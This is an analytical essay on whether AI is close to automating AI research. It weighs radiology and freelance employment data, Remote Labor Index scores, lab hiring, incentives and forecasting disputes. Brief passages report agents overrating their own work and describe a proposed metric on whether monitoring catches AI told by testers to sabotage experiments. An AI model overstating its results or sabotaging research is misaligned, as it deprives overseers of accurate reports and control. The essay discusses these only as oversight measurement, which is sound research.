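The number of radiologists is, on its own, weak evidence of demand for them. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* points out that the supply of radiologists is artificially limited, so a fall in demand might lower their pay without reducing their numbers. But their pay went up, so demand has probably grown.

US rules would protect radiologists even if the models were much better. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan to be read only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes by itself. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* describes a random sample of ten AI radiology products, none of which patients could legally use on their own. Providers could bill extra for only one of the ten, and only when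 it was combined with human labour.

These rules are hard to separate from the models' weaknesses. One reader of that post objected that the products may be restricted partly because they don't work well enough. The FDA sets a stricter standard for software that works without a doctor, but a few products have met it. One is IDx-DR, which checks for eye damage caused by diabetes. It can be used only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with this damage, and it has to stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. Its maker promises to pay for harm caused by the software's errors if the clinic followed the instructions. A sufficiently reliable product can therefore get past both the regulator and the insurers, at least for one narrow task.

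Hinton now says his prediction was "way early". In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he gives two reasons: cheaper readings led to more scans, and his idea of the job came from a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted images. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, according to Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities?* (2026).

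A rough calculation shows that both of Hinton's reasons matter. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. Suppose AI made interpretation instant and the other duties grew in proportion to the number of scans. Each scan would then need 64% as much radiologist time, so hospitals would need the same number of radiologists if they did about 1.56 times as many scans (1 / 0.64).

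An increase of 56% is large but has a precedent. After hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. From 2000 to 2008, imaging per insured American rose by 60%. But a radiologist who works from home and spends 90% of her time interpreting images would need ten times as many scans to stay equally busy.

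AI probably explains only part of the recent growth in demand. Radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, but the US population was also getting older, and Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is also short of 600 imaging technologists, who carry out the scans. That shortage is evidence of demand for scans, but it has almost no bearing on whether AI can interpret them.

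All four reasons for a job to survive apply to radiology, so the profession's growth is weak evidence of how close AI is to taking over AI research. Most radiology models are also narrow image classifiers, which have little in common with the agents that now write code at AI labs. Still, radiology is a useful warning that automating the most visible task in a job can leave most of the job in place. Writing code may be the equivalent task in AI research. Agents already write most of Anthropic's code, but the company still needs its researchers.

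### Translation, customer support and moderation

Translation and customer support have fewer protections than radiology. A court may require a certified translator, but nobody needs a licence to translate a hotel's website. A client who prefers AI can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anyone.

Some clients seem to have done this. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports a count of more than 2.2 million projects on Upwork, a large website for hiring freelancers. Translation postings fell by 20% in 2025 and writing postings by 32%. But postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, including by 27% in IT and networking, so part of the fall in translation may be due to Upwork or the wider economy. Upwork's managers have told investors that AI is reducing demand for contracts worth $500 or less.

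A longer study found a smaller effect. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, past jobs and client ratings also became weaker predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a stronger one. Perhaps clients saw less reason to pay for expertise once AI could provide an adequate substitute. The study suggests that AI can reduce the value of a skill well before it eliminates the job.

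The evidence on customer support is weaker. In a February press release, Upwork (2026) said that demand for its most sought-after skills had held steady, even in supposedly vulnerable fields such as customer support. Upwork earns money when clients hire people, so it has an interest in reporting strong demand. A list of the most sought-after skills will also tend to leave out skills that clients no longer want. Upwork also reported that demand for people who can build AI chatbots grew by 71%, and some of those chatbots presumably do customer support work.

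The second premise is false for content moderation. Mousa notes that machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. A single wrong decision usually does little harm, the volume is enormous, and the company that owns the platform can automate the work without anyone's permission. AI labs are similarly free to automate their own research, but much of that research is far less repetitive than moderation, so they could still need people.

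### Tests on paid remote work

Employment figures mix all four reasons together. A cleaner test is to give AI systems jobs that people have been paid to do and see whether a client would accept the results. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) does this with 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including product designs, animated adverts, data analysis and web apps. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare each AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The projects exclude physical work and direct contact with clients, so the index doesn't cover customer support.

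No regulator or office manager stands in the way here, so failure means that the AI system couldn't do the job with the tools and budget it had. The best scores have risen quickly, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*:

| AI system | Projects done at least as well as the professional |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
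| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Part of the rise comes from better conditions. The agents at launch could spend up to $30 on each project, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could spend up to $50 and Fable 5 up to $150. The newest three also ran with better software, including a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Still, a sixfold rise in less than a year is hard to attribute to these changes alone. Companies have since released stronger models than Fable 5.

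At 15.8%, an agent may not be worth trying first. Suppose a client spends the full $150 on Fable 5 and pays a freelancer $200 if it fails. The expected cost is:

150 + 0.842 × 200 ≈ $318

She would do better to hire the freelancer immediately. The agent would save her money only on projects that normally cost more than about $950, even before counting the time she would spend checking its work. The calculation is somewhat biased against the agent, because many projects cost less than the cap. But it shows that even firms that adapt quickly may have good reasons to keep hiring people.

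AI systems do much better on tests with more detailed instructions. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* compares the Remote Labor Index with GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations. In 2025, human judges preferred the best model's work to the professional's 47% of the time on GDPval, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. GDPval's tasks come with detailed instructions, which freelance clients often don't give.

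Even the projects in the Remote Labor Index are simpler than a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that these projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could take over a profession. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because a system that can't finish a self-contained project is unlikely to manage a full job that includes such projects.

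Some of the failures involve skills an AI researcher doesn't need, such as transcribing music or modeling the prongs of an engagement ring, which Fable 5 did badly. Other failures are more relevant. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* found that about 36% of failed projects from the early agents were incomplete. The Center for AI Safety says that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work and rarely examine it critically, much like the agents in the shadow evaluations. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen.

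The center also built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators. The judge had matched their overall score on earlier models, but it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while the human evaluators scored it at 6.3%. AI systems also produced many of the ratings in Anthropic's figures on its own research, which is a reason to treat those figures with more caution. The error may be smaller there, because code is easier to judge than a bathroom design.

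### Whether easier jobs should go first

The Remote Labor Index is also evidence against the first premise. Models usually do worse on METR's software tasks as the tasks get longer, but their success on the Index's freelance projects doesn't fall as the time a person needed increases. Current models can finish some coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they can't do some jobs that a skilled professional finishes quickly, such as playtesting a real-time game. If no single scale of difficulty covers both kinds of work, AI could master research before it masters many jobs that people find easier.

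*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on the other side. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of how well AI did over 6,000 text-based tasks. The results mostly showed steady improvement across many tasks (a "rising tide") rather than sudden jumps in ability on a narrow set of them (a "crashing wave"). If that pattern holds for AI research, agents are unlikely to master it while remaining poor at most other writing and analysis.

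The two results are compatible because Mertens and colleagues chose tasks that language models could plausibly do, while the Remote Labor Index includes video, audio and 3D design. The first premise is therefore more reasonable for text-based office work than for work in general. It also leaves out the extra effort labs put into training models for their own research, which could allow research to be automated sooner than even other text-based work.

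### Employment and adoption

Employment data are mixed, and the clearest signs of trouble are among young workers. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated "Canaries", their Stanford study of AI and employment. The update found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but its title begins with "No Widespread Displacement".

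The pattern is similar on Upwork, where Huxiu reports that the share of projects at entry level fell from nearly 15% in 2024 to under 9% in 2025. The number of these projects then fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole. Employers may be giving AI the simple, well-specified work they used to give beginners, while keeping experienced people to decide what to do and check the results. AI labs seem to divide work between agents and researchers in much the same way.

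Given these figures, the second premise is too strong as stated, because AI has probably replaced some workers or reduced the hiring of new ones. But a 19% gap among the youngest workers is far from the disappearance of a profession, and it could have other causes. The data would look much the same if firms cut junior hiring because they expect AI to improve, or because business is slow.

Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that close to 53% of the population had adopted generative AI within three years of its launch. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to responses to a US Census Bureau question that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August. In a July press release from Upwork (2026), the economist Nick Bloom, who advises the company, says that most firms in his survey of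 nearly 6,000 executives reported little measurable impact from AI.

Firms would be slow to adopt AI if it were not yet good enough, but also if it were good enough and managers were slow to reorganise, so adoption rates can't show which explanation is right. They also count a firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails the same as one that has handed a department's work to agents.

Demand can rise quickly where AI makes work cheaper. On Upwork, the number of new contracts for creative work with generative AI rose by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total earnings rose by about 65% (1.9 × 0.87 ≈ 1.65). Some of this growth may be work that moved from older categories. Experts who used AI within established professions did better, with 72% more work and earnings up 22%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, also found that AI-related projects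 have larger budgets and take more hours.

### Hiring at AI labs

AI labs still hire researchers and engineers. This seems like better evidence about AI research than the fact that radiologists still have jobs, because it concerns AI research directly and because regulation and slow adoption can explain little of it. If agents could already replace a lab's researchers, the lab would have a strong reason to spend their salaries on chips instead.

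Hiring is good evidence that full replacement hasn't happened yet, but much weaker evidence about whether it is close. If a lab expects agents to replace a new researcher in two years, but she will repay the cost of hiring her in six months, the lab should still hire her, especially if its rivals are hiring too. It might even want more researchers as automation approaches, since each can get more done by directing more agents. Rising demand for researchers would then hide the approach of full automation, much as rising demand for scans has kept radiologists busy.

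A lab's total headcount is a particularly poor measure of how much of its research is automated, because it includes salespeople, lawyers and data center staff. A fall in research hiring would also be weak evidence of automation, since a lab that is short of chips has less use for extra researchers.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of labs still hiring researchers today is 85% if full automation of AI research is a few years away and 95% if it is much further off. Someone who started with equal odds on the two possibilities would, on seeing that labs are still hiring, lower the chance that automation is near from 50% to about 47%. Hiring at labs is evidence about the job in question, AI research, but at this stage it should barely change anyone's estimate.

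### How far to update

The same calculation can show how much the other observations should matter. The probabilities are again illustrative, and in each case the person starts by giving a 50% chance that AI research will be automated soon.

| Observation | Probability if near | Probability if far | Updated chance that it is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists keep their jobs | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 46% |
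| AI persistently fails at unregulated remote work | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25% |

Radiologists would probably keep their jobs whether or not automated AI research were near, so their continued employment lowers the estimate by only about 4 points. AI's persistent failure at remote work would be much more surprising if automated research were near, because neither regulation nor slow adoption could easily explain it.

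Under these assumptions, it would take more than six independent observations as weak as the one about radiologists to match the effect of AI's persistent failure at remote work. A list of regulated professions wouldn't provide that many. If licensing and liability protect doctors, lawyers and pharmacists alike, the survival of the second and third professions adds little evidence beyond the first.

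The 25% applies only if AI persistently fails, which doesn't describe the present evidence well. Fable 5 completed only 16% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but the best score had risen sixfold in less than a year. Someone might start with a 50% estimate that automated research is near. If she thinks such a low but fast-rising score had a 50% chance of appearing by now if automated research is near and a 40% chance if it is far, she should raise her estimate to about 56%. If the best scores stayed near 16% for another two years, the 25% would be much closer to the right answer.

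The 0.3 also depends on how well skill at AI research carries over to other work. Someone who thinks labs could automate research with systems trained narrowly for it would not be surprised if those systems failed at jewellery design and video editing. If she raised the 0.3 to 0.7, persistent failure would lower her estimate only to about 44%.

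## Why the two sides read the same evidence differently

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on automating AI research, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues, who wrote up the discussions in January 2026, concluded that new data might not settle the dispute in advance, because each group's assumptions about how AI research works let it explain why a surprising result won't last.

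### Rival pictures of AI research

Participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. Toner and colleagues describe four of these pictures. The last column shows what a steep rise in the amount of code a lab produces would mean under each one.

| Picture | Assumption | Expected result | Reading of a rise in code output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over more and more of the work, and faster progress soon clears any bottleneck | AI far more capable than people, who drop out of the research | An early stage of the loop |
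| Fizzle | AI takes over more of the work, but the extra research yields too little to keep the loop going | Highly automated research and an early plateau | Real help that will bring smaller and smaller gains |
| Amdahl's law | AI can't do some activities, such as devising new research programmes or operating data centres | A manageable pace, with people closely involved | Relief of one constraint, after which the others set the pace |
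| Expanding pie | Further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Possibly very fast progress, with people still central | Time freed for researchers to spend on the new work |

Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer fits every row, and so do many apparent setbacks. For example, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard in 2025. Someone expecting slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the screen and predict that performance would jump once engineers fixed it.

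Good results are just as ambiguous. If AI can do a growing share of research tasks, one person will expect this to speed up the automation of the rest. Another will reply that AI is taking the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so fast progress on them only means that it will sooner reach the harder tasks, where progress will stall.

Amdahl's law shows how little the early evidence can reveal. These are the speeds it gives if AI does its share of the work almost instantly:

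| Share automated | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

A lab that has automated half its work has doubled its speed. Its records up to that point could be identical whether automation later stops at 60% or continues to 99%, yet the eventual speeds differ by a factor of 40. Nearly all of the disagreement is about the highest levels of automation, for which nobody has data.

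Workshop participants also disagreed about how well AI that can do AI research would do at other work. Toner and colleagues trace part of this disagreement to "serial experimentation". In many sciences, even the best experts must see the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Someone who thinks simulations and robotic laboratories can remove most of that waiting will expect a short gap between automated AI research and large effects elsewhere.

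Evidence can change minds. METR's November report shifted the views of several well-informed people, and Toner and colleagues doubt only that evidence can settle the question in advance. The two sides disagree partly because they hold different assumptions, but also because they see different evidence.

### What only the labs can see

Anyone outside an AI company judges its progress from the models it has released and the figures it chooses to publish. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the companies have stronger models in-house and run them with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary user. The number is imprecise, but the gap would still be large if it were 100 times too high. A lab can find out what thousands of agents do when they work together for a week, which a subscriber can't do.

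The labs' unreleased models may be less far ahead of public ones than outsiders imagine. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post about METR's published scores, notes that two of Anthropic's unreleased models shared dates with public ones and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. If that gap is typical, outsiders are missing more information about how the labs use their models than about the models themselves.

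Outsiders also have to trust summaries. Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report. METR still found the case inadequate. A member of the public reading the same report could not have told whether the unpublished evidence was strong or weak.

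METR's later investigation was close to an experiment on this cause of disagreement. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, but after eleven weeks with Anthropic's data, most of those on the project were convinced it had happened. He is puzzled that this surprised people, since lab employees had been saying for months that what they saw alarmed them. He thinks outsiders should have expected anyone with access to react the same way.

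This suggests, but doesn't prove, that part of the gap between insiders and outsiders comes from unequal access to information. Eleven weeks of frequent meetings with a company's researchers could also spread the company's way of thinking. Full access didn't remove the uncertainty, since METR says that its own staff and Anthropic's are both very unsure how to combine the evidence.

Access can differ even within one organisation. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hasn't seen the unredacted report. She bases her view that Anthropic has already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" on the public text.

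### Money, reputation and caution

Toner and colleagues warn that companies may share information selectively to support stories that attract investment. Anthropic has an unusually strong reason to do so, because it is planning to sell shares and a company sounds more valuable if its product is learning to build its own successor. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the sale, planned for November, could be the biggest ever.

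Yet Anthropic also has reasons to play down its acceleration. Crossing its own threshold commits it to expensive precautions, and an alarming figure could attract regulators. METR compared Anthropic's public August report with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The understatement could have been innocent, but a reader who discounted the report as hype would have ended up further from METR's assessment.

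The documents for the share sale are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Cotra quotes Anthropic as writing in its early November filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic states in its latest filing that it has crossed the threshold. A filing deserves more trust than a blog post because investors can sue over false statements in it. But they can also sue over omitted risks, which encourages a company's lawyers to list every danger.

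Sceptics have incentives too, though usually smaller ones. An academic who predicts a revolution that doesn't arrive may be criticised for years, as Hinton was for his advice about radiologists, while one who fails to predict a revolution shares the mistake with many others. This rewards cautious forecasts whether or not they are accurate. Forecasters who became known for short timelines have the opposite incentive, because a long delay would damage their reputations.

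METR is funded by donations, according to KSL, but it can't do this kind of work unless the companies keep cooperating, which might tempt it to soften its criticism of them. Its published criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that it resists that temptation.

None of these motives shows that a claim is false. Suppose a lab would announce that AI was greatly speeding up its research 95% of the time if that were true, and 50% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. For a knowledgeable outsider with nothing to gain, the figures might be 90% and 10%, for a ratio of 9. The lab's incentive makes its announcement much weaker evidence, but it still counts slightly in favor of the claim, so treating it as evidence *against* the claim is a mistake.

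### Trends and precedents

Two people with the same information and no stake in the answer can still disagree if one extends recent trends and the other starts from history.

METR's original time-horizon chart, published in 2025, showed that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. Many readers took this to mean that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the study revealed little about AGI, though it did count against the most aggressive forecasts.

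Going from a horizon of one hour to one of 167 hours, about a working month, takes log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at seven months per doubling. That is far too slow for someone who expected AGI in 2026 and alarmingly fast for someone who expected it in 2060. The date matters for AGI only if success at month-long test tasks means an AI system can do most jobs. Second Thoughts doubted this because language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

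Even people who trust trends have to choose which years to include. After METR updated its figures in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from an earlier estimate of 3.3-fold. At the new rate, the same 167-fold increase takes about 2.2 years instead of 4.3. The post took this to suggest a median of three years to AGI, but also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It predicted a slowdown because labs had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of total computing power, its use can't keep growing faster than the total.

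The historical approach begins with earlier technologies. Factories, for example, took decades to get large productivity gains from electricity because owners first had to rebuild them around electric motors. Toner and colleagues cite *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, as an example of the slower view and *AI 2027* as an example of the faster one.

Precedents of this kind are a better guide to offices and hospitals than to AI labs, which adopt their own models quickly. So someone could accept that electricity spread slowly and still expect automated AI research soon. The precedents would then be evidence mainly against the rest of the economy changing as fast as AI research.

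Most forecasters combine trends with precedent, and the weight they give each affects how far new evidence moves their estimates. Suppose a new report raises the trend-based chance of automated AI research by 2029 from 40% to 70%, while the chance based on precedent stays at 5%. Forecasters who give more weight to trends will raise their overall estimates more.

| Weight on trends | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change |
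|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 57% | 24 points |
| 20% | 12% | 18% | 6 points |

Someone who gives more weight to precedent than to trends may have read the report just as carefully as someone who does the opposite. She would be making a mistake only if she never adjusted those weights. If trend-based forecasts keep beating the ones based on precedent, she should start to trust trends more.

### Who gets asked

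Toner and colleagues observe that the idea of automated AI research having huge consequences is widespread among frontier developers and almost unheard of in many other circles. Insiders' better information could explain this difference, but so could a tendency for people who already take the idea seriously to join these companies.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, 200 expect automated research within a few years. Half of those 200 take jobs at leading labs because they think the most important work is there, and so do 5% of the other 800. The labs then employ 140 of the researchers, and 100 of those (71%) have short timelines, compared with 12% of the 860 who stayed outside. A survey would show a large difference between insiders and outsiders even though nobody had learned anything at work or changed their mind to please an employer.

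The same sorting affects everyone else in the dispute. People who think the subject is silly rarely become full-time AI forecasters or attend a day-and-a-half workshop on it. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement would be among randomly chosen computer scientists. A random sample would have a different weakness, because most of its members would never have thought much about the question.

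### Track records

If it is so hard to judge the arguments, past accuracy might show whom to trust. Both sides have embarrassing results to explain.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark scores suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. This is serious but not decisive evidence against the panel's long timelines, because experts can underestimate test scores and still be right that high scores will change less than people expect.

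On Metaculus, the forecast date for "weakly general AI" has moved later, which looks like an error in the opposite direction. Some of that movement is automatic. If forecasters always think there is a 2% chance of the event in any given month, the median date is always about 34 months away, so it moves a month later every month without anyone becoming more pessimistic. Only faster movement would suggest the earlier forecasts were too bold. The date also partly depends on whether anyone runs the tests the question requires.

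Rodriguez and Naam reach opposite assessments of *AI 2027*. Rodriguez points out that AI research in the scenario doesn't speed up as much as METR found until early 2027, so reality may be a few months ahead. Naam looks at the length of real tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI, and finds that it is far behind the scenario and falling further back. Both assessments could be fair, because a lab may be able to double its pace with agents that still need frequent help. In that case, the scenario was right about the speed of research but wrong about how labs would reach it.

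Lab leaders have made bold, dated predictions. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would write all code for software engineers within a year. Two months after that deadline, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and the traceable share elsewhere was much lower. His forecast was clearly wrong for software engineers in general, but only slightly early for his own company.

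Amodei's prediction was also easy to misread, because writing code and taking over an engineer's work are different milestones. In August 2025, Anthropic studied 132 of its engineers, who said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks to Claude, mainly tedious ones. Correctly predicting the first milestone should therefore add little confidence in forecasts of the second.

OpenAI can claim to have met its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, since it announced that month that it had one. But OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, measured the results and declared success itself. Even if the announcement was entirely accurate, an outside judge who looked at how often people still had to intervene could reasonably have reached a different verdict.

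These records don't show which group forecasts better. The labs' misses mostly concern how completely AI would take over some kind of work, while the experts' misses concern how quickly scores would rise. A forecaster could therefore expect very capable models soon and complete automation much later. But the sample is small, and people tend to remember the failures that support their own view.

### Reactions to METR's November report

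Some of the largest changes of mind came from people who already worried about fast AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong, and that METR's findings led him to think superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every field) is much more likely within one to two years. His colleague Buck Shlegeris now sees about a one-in-three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within the next year. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also moved their predicted dates much earlier.

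Cotra found that if the acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. The benchmark data can't yet show whether the acceleration is compounding.

Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly, towards faster progress and fewer bottlenecks, because he had already made the major changes. He points out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who believed that estimate had less reason to be shocked by METR's figure of 2. Greenblatt's caution about the labs' numbers had served him well when he disputed Anthropic's claim of a fourfold uplift, but here it seems to have led him to estimate too low.

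Mowshowitz says that people who had to make major updates must have been wrong before. This is too strict, because even a good forecaster should see events she gives a 20% chance happen one time in five, and should change her view a lot when one does. His criticism is fairer when the earlier probability was tiny. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given this much acceleration less than a 4% chance, which suggests a problem with the model.

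Others accepted METR's data but not its explanation. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fits the scores quite well. That is still a real acceleration, but smaller than METR's headline figure.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a more thorough alternative in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts. On the public version of the index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling only about a year later. Nobody credits coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training, but later.

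OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, apparently without much help from agents, which counts against METR's argument that a research breakthrough can't explain why Anthropic's acceleration has lasted. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its scores began to climb faster. If reasoning training explains the acceleration, it must have taken until autumn to reach the necessary scale. METR's staff had the data to check this, but it isn't available to outsiders.

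## Observations that would change each side's mind

Evidence can settle part of this dispute only if the short-timeline and long-timeline views predict clearly different results and both sides accept the measurement before they know the result. Most figures that AI companies publish fail at least one of these conditions.

The share of code that AI writes barely helps distinguish the two views. At Anthropic it had passed 80% by May 2026. Someone who expects almost fully automated AI research by 2028 might give a 95% chance that it reaches 99% next year. Someone who thinks agents will write all the code while people make the important decisions for another twenty years might give a 90% chance. If it did reach 99%, the likelihood ratio would be 0.95 / 0.9 ≈ 1.06, which would raise a 50% estimate that the first view is right to about 51%.

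The amount of code isn't a much better measure. Kwa inferred an uplift above 2 from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code, but a commenter on Kwa's post objected that a team might test many more product ideas and still find good ones only about as often as before. Another comment suggests that even instant coding could only double the amount of code people produce, if every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions and the other work used to take half of their time. On that assumption, an eightfold rise means projects now contain much more code than they used to, and the count can't show whether the extra code is useful.

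Staff estimates of their own productivity fail the second condition. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Few sceptics would have predicted a real twelvefold increase, but they have good reason to reject the measurement, because METR's 2025 trial showed how badly people can misjudge their own speed.

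### Indicators that researchers have proposed

Toner and colleagues sort the CSET workshop's list of things to watch into broad abilities, tests of specific research skills, and signs from inside AI companies. They rank the research skills from engineering at the lowest level, through running experiments and having ideas, to strategy and leadership at the highest. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. They suggest watching how fast AI progresses through the lower levels, because data on the top ones may not appear until shortly before full automation.

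They consider three indicators especially valuable and easy to collect now: success at long tasks, measurements of research progress, and researchers' own impressions. They rate three others as especially valuable but don't mark them as easy to collect: success at "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, depend on a lot of context or involve other people; learning new facts and skills on the job; and the size and sophistication of the tasks that companies delegate to AI. Tests of messy work and of learning on the job would distinguish the two views better than tests of long tasks, since many sceptics already expect agents to do well at long tasks with clear goals.

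Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics. Four measure only whether people can still oversee the research. One of these is how often a company's monitoring catches an AI system that testers have told to sabotage an experiment. The other ten could show how automated the research is or how fast it is progressing, but each could also change for other reasons.

| Metric | Change that would suggest more automation | What else could cause it |
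|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Higher scores | The test leaked into the training data |
| Trials of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams | AI-only teams do best | The human participants weren't very skilled |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Falls faster than before | Better data or larger training runs |
| Staff reports of productivity | Larger reported gains | Novelty |
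| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | A larger part | Staff describe the same decisions differently |
| Researchers' time | Moves from doing the work to directing and reviewing agents | The company changed its priorities |
| Number of researchers | Falls | Funding or the job market |
| Computing power for internal agents | Grows faster than use by customers | Weak demand from customers |
| Capital's share of research spending | Rises | Bigger training runs or dearer chips |
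| Actions that agents may take without approval | A longer list | People were already approving everything without looking |

Capital's share of research spending can rise considerably for reasons other than automation. A lab that spends $1 billion on research computing and $200 million on wages has a capital share of 83%. If it doubles its computing budget and automates nothing, the share rises to 91%.

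Chan and colleagues also warn that many of their metrics lag behind events, and that the last bottleneck may matter more than all the others. A lab could automate nearly everything and still depend on people to set the direction of research. If AI then took over that task, progress might speed up enormously while most of the metrics barely changed.

The six tests below are meant to avoid these problems. Their thresholds are suggestions that no lab or forecaster has adopted. Most have a deadline of the end of 2027, because the boldest forecasts predict a superhuman AI researcher that year. If the labs deliberately slow down, the deadlines should be extended by the length of the slowdown.

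### Acceleration at several labs

METR's finding at Anthropic would be much more persuasive if investigators repeated it at two other labs and accounted for compute separately. They would measure how much faster each lab's software is improving than in an agreed earlier period, counting unreleased models, and then remove the effect of extra R&D compute. In Greenblatt's formula, a lab with twice the R&D compute it would have had at its old growth rate makes software progress 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37 times as fast. If its software is improving 3 times as fast, the researchers and their agents account for the remaining factor of 3 / 1.37 ≈ 2.2.

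The short-timeline view predicts that this remaining factor will be at least 2 at all three labs for a full year, with no slowdown in the second half. The long-timeline view predicts a brief speedup at one or two labs, then a return towards the old pace. A factor below 1.3 at two or more of the labs would be good evidence for the long-timeline view.

Anthropic's factor may already be above 2. Assuming better software supplies half of the company's progress, METR's estimate of AI's contribution implies a factor of about 2.3 if R&D compute grew no faster than before, but only about 1.6 if compute rose in step with uplift, as Tadepalli's argument suggests. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer without the compute data.

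The two sides would first have to agree on a method, since METR's estimate for Anthropic varied widely by method. They would also need a common baseline. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic's policy compares the present with progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR's baseline starts in March 2024.

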